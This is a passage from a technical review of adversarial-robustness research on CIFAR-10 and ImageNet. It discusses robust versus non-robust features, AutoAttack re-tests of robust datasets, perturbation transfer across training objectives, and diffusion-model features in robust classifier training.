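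Non-robust features were also somewhat useful on CIFAR-10. In a related test, a contrastive network had 78.5% accuracy on unmodified images. If the network behind the 0.433 score was about as accurate, the score corresponds to roughly 34% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from leaked robust features, as in Goh's analysis of the relabeled images.

The researchers also made non-robust datasets by attacking networks trained with the label-free objectives, which removes the advantage that classification had in the first comparison. Here the images started from random noise, and the scores are plain accuracy on CIFAR-10:

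| Objective of the attacked network | Classification | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each dataset worked best for the objective it came from. This is better evidence that non-robust features depend on the objective, because classification now does poorly too. The pattern is clear for contrastive learning and diffusion, but the dataset from the masked network worked almost as well for contrastive learning as for masked modeling.

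### The robust dataset under AutoAttack

The second result counts against robust features, or at least against the dataset meant to isolate them. Ilyas and colleagues found that standard training on the robust dataset gave a network 21.85% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, measured with PGD. Li, Wang and colleagues made new robust datasets from two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations and the other against $\ell_\infty$. They used standard training on these datasets, then attacked the resulting classifiers with AutoAttack and with 1,000 steps of PGD.

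| Source of the robust dataset | Attack norm and radius | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$-robust network | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 15.71% | 3.65% |
| $\ell_2$-robust network | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 6.36% | 0.54% |
| $\ell_\infty$-robust network | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 13.96% | 5.03% |
| $\ell_\infty$-robust network | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 17.63% | 3.52% |

Most of the apparent robustness disappeared under the stronger attack. The researchers suspect gradient masking, in which a network's gradients lead PGD away from perturbations that would fool it. They suggest the robust dataset might cause this because its images were made with a PGD-like search, but did not test the explanation. Nikolaos Tsilivis and colleagues had already found in 2022 that classifiers trained on the robust dataset were not robust.

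Training with the other objectives did not help. These are the AutoAttack results at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, including a robust dataset made from a network that had learned by adversarial contrastive training:

| Training images | Classification | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.22% | 2.33% | 3.41% |
| Robust dataset from a classifier | 3.52% | 0.23% | 2.73% | 2.54% |
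| Robust dataset from a contrastive network | 2.21% | 1.28% | 1.16% | 1.19% |

The worst scores across objectives are 0.00%, 0.23% and 1.16%. For diffusion, both robust datasets gave slightly lower robust accuracy than ordinary images.

Data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training, makes a large difference for classifiers. In a separate test on the dataset from the $\ell_2$-robust network, the researchers varied the augmentation and again used AutoAttack:

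| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and color changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

The best $\ell_2$ result, 20.76%, is close to the original 21.85%, although the attack is stronger. Even the result without augmentation is more than twice the 3.65% in the main experiment. How robust a classifier becomes when trained on a robust dataset therefore seems to depend heavily on training details, and the main results probably understate how much robustness is possible. Still, the best result is far below that of adversarial training on the original images. Augmentation while training the linear classifier did not make the label-free networks meaningfully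 robust.

### Whether better data would be enough

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that removing non-robust features from the training data is not enough to make a network robust. In their view, some of the vulnerability comes from the network and how it is trained, so a defense has to address both the data and the network.

A defender of the original account can reply that the robust dataset still contains some non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such a dataset go back to non-robust features, which fits this reply and the view that training is at fault equally well.

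The re-test did not include the smaller $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, at which the original experiment found much more robustness. Crawford and colleagues' replication also found considerable robustness at an $\ell_\infty$ radius only slightly smaller than the re-test's, but it used a targeted attack, which is easier to withstand than AutoAttack. Testing well-augmented classifiers with AutoAttack at several small radii would show how much of the original effect remains.

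However, if the two kinds of features are entangled in photographs, it may be impossible to make a pure dataset. The claim that suitable data alone would make a network robust would then be hard to test and of little practical use.

Under the original definition, a feature's usefulness depends only on whether it predicts the label. A pattern that helps classify new photographs is therefore useful even if a network trained to fill in missing patches never learns it. The results of Li, Wang and colleagues limit claims about how general non-robust features are, but they do not show that these features fail to predict labels.

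### Transfer between objectives

If non-robust features depend on the objective, perturbations should transfer poorly between networks trained with different objectives. Li, Wang and colleagues first attacked a classifier and a contrastive network, each with both the classification loss and the contrastive loss. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other, even within the same network.

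This is partly because the contrastive attack by default includes random image alterations and some extra layers that contrastive learning uses only during training. In one comparison, this attack lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, or to 59.8% without the alterations and extra layers. A simpler attack, which pushed the image's representation as far as possible from the original, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The objectives are therefore less separate than the first comparison suggests.

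The researchers then used the classification loss for every attack and varied only the networks. Perturbations transferred well among three classifiers with different designs (a ResNet, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) but poorly between networks trained with different objectives. The masked and diffusion networks also had their own architectures, which could account for some of the difference. Transfer was also poor between a classifier and a contrastive network, which is a cleaner comparison because both were ResNets.

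Springer and colleagues found that perturbations from slightly robust classifiers transfer to CLIP. This seems to contradict the results of Li, Wang and colleagues, but they used standard classifiers, and perturbations from a standard classifier almost never transferred to CLIP either. The two sets of results are consistent if a standard classifier's perturbations mainly change non-robust features specific to its objective, while a slightly robust classifier's perturbations change more features that networks with other objectives also use.

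Other differences may contribute. CLIP learned from captions, which often name the object in the picture, so its objective is closer to classification than label-free objectives are. Springer and colleagues also allowed larger perturbations and generated them with a slightly robust classifier, which has smoother gradients. Attacking the contrastive, masked and diffusion networks with perturbations from such a classifier would be a more direct test.

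### Robust classifiers and diffusion models

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares the representations of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench with those of a diffusion model. It measures similarity with a variant of CKA that focuses on nearest neighbors, not with transferred attacks. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy tended to have representations closer to the diffusion model's, but the correlation was weak.

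The way the best classifiers are trained could explain the correlation. Many of them learned from large numbers of images generated by diffusion models, which may be why they resemble a diffusion model. These images may also improve robustness scores. *Rethinking RobustBench* reports that synthetic training sets are more similar to the test images than the original training set is, and that robustness rises with this similarity. More synthetic data could therefore increase both robustness and resemblance to a diffusion model, even if neither causes the other. Huang and colleagues also note that the more robust classifiers tend to have higher clean accuracy, which could by itself bring their representations closer to those of other good networks.

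Their main experiment avoids the first problem. During adversarial training, they added a loss term that rewarded a classifier when its representation of a perturbed image could be mapped to a diffusion model's representation of the original. Without any synthetic images, this raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 55.27% to 57.71%. A diffusion model's representation therefore contains information that helps a robust classifier, although the gain in robustness is modest.

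Training on noisy images does not seem to be enough to produce this benefit. When the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% for the diffusion model and 63.35% for adversarial training without any such target. (These three runs used a million synthetic images.)

A diffusion model's features are only partly robust. A linear classifier on top of them withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Huang and colleagues kept the noise fixed in this test because random noise can make an attack fail, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. When they re-tested an earlier diffusion-based classifier with an attack that accounts for the randomness, its robust accuracy fell from a reported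 46.0% to 17.3%.

Features from networks trained with other objectives did not work as targets. On ImageNet, the researchers tried MAE, CLIP and DINOv3, another network trained without labels. Adversarial training collapsed within the first few passes through the data every time, even when they reduced the weight of the added term to a twelfth of its usual value. They suggest that these networks' features are too unstable under perturbation because the networks did not learn to remove noise.

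The failure with MAE is consistent with its high score on the robust dataset. That score shows that masked modeling can learn from images in which robust features predict the label. Matching an MAE network trained on ordinary photographs requires more, because a classifier under attack has to reproduce the network's fragile features as well as its robust ones.
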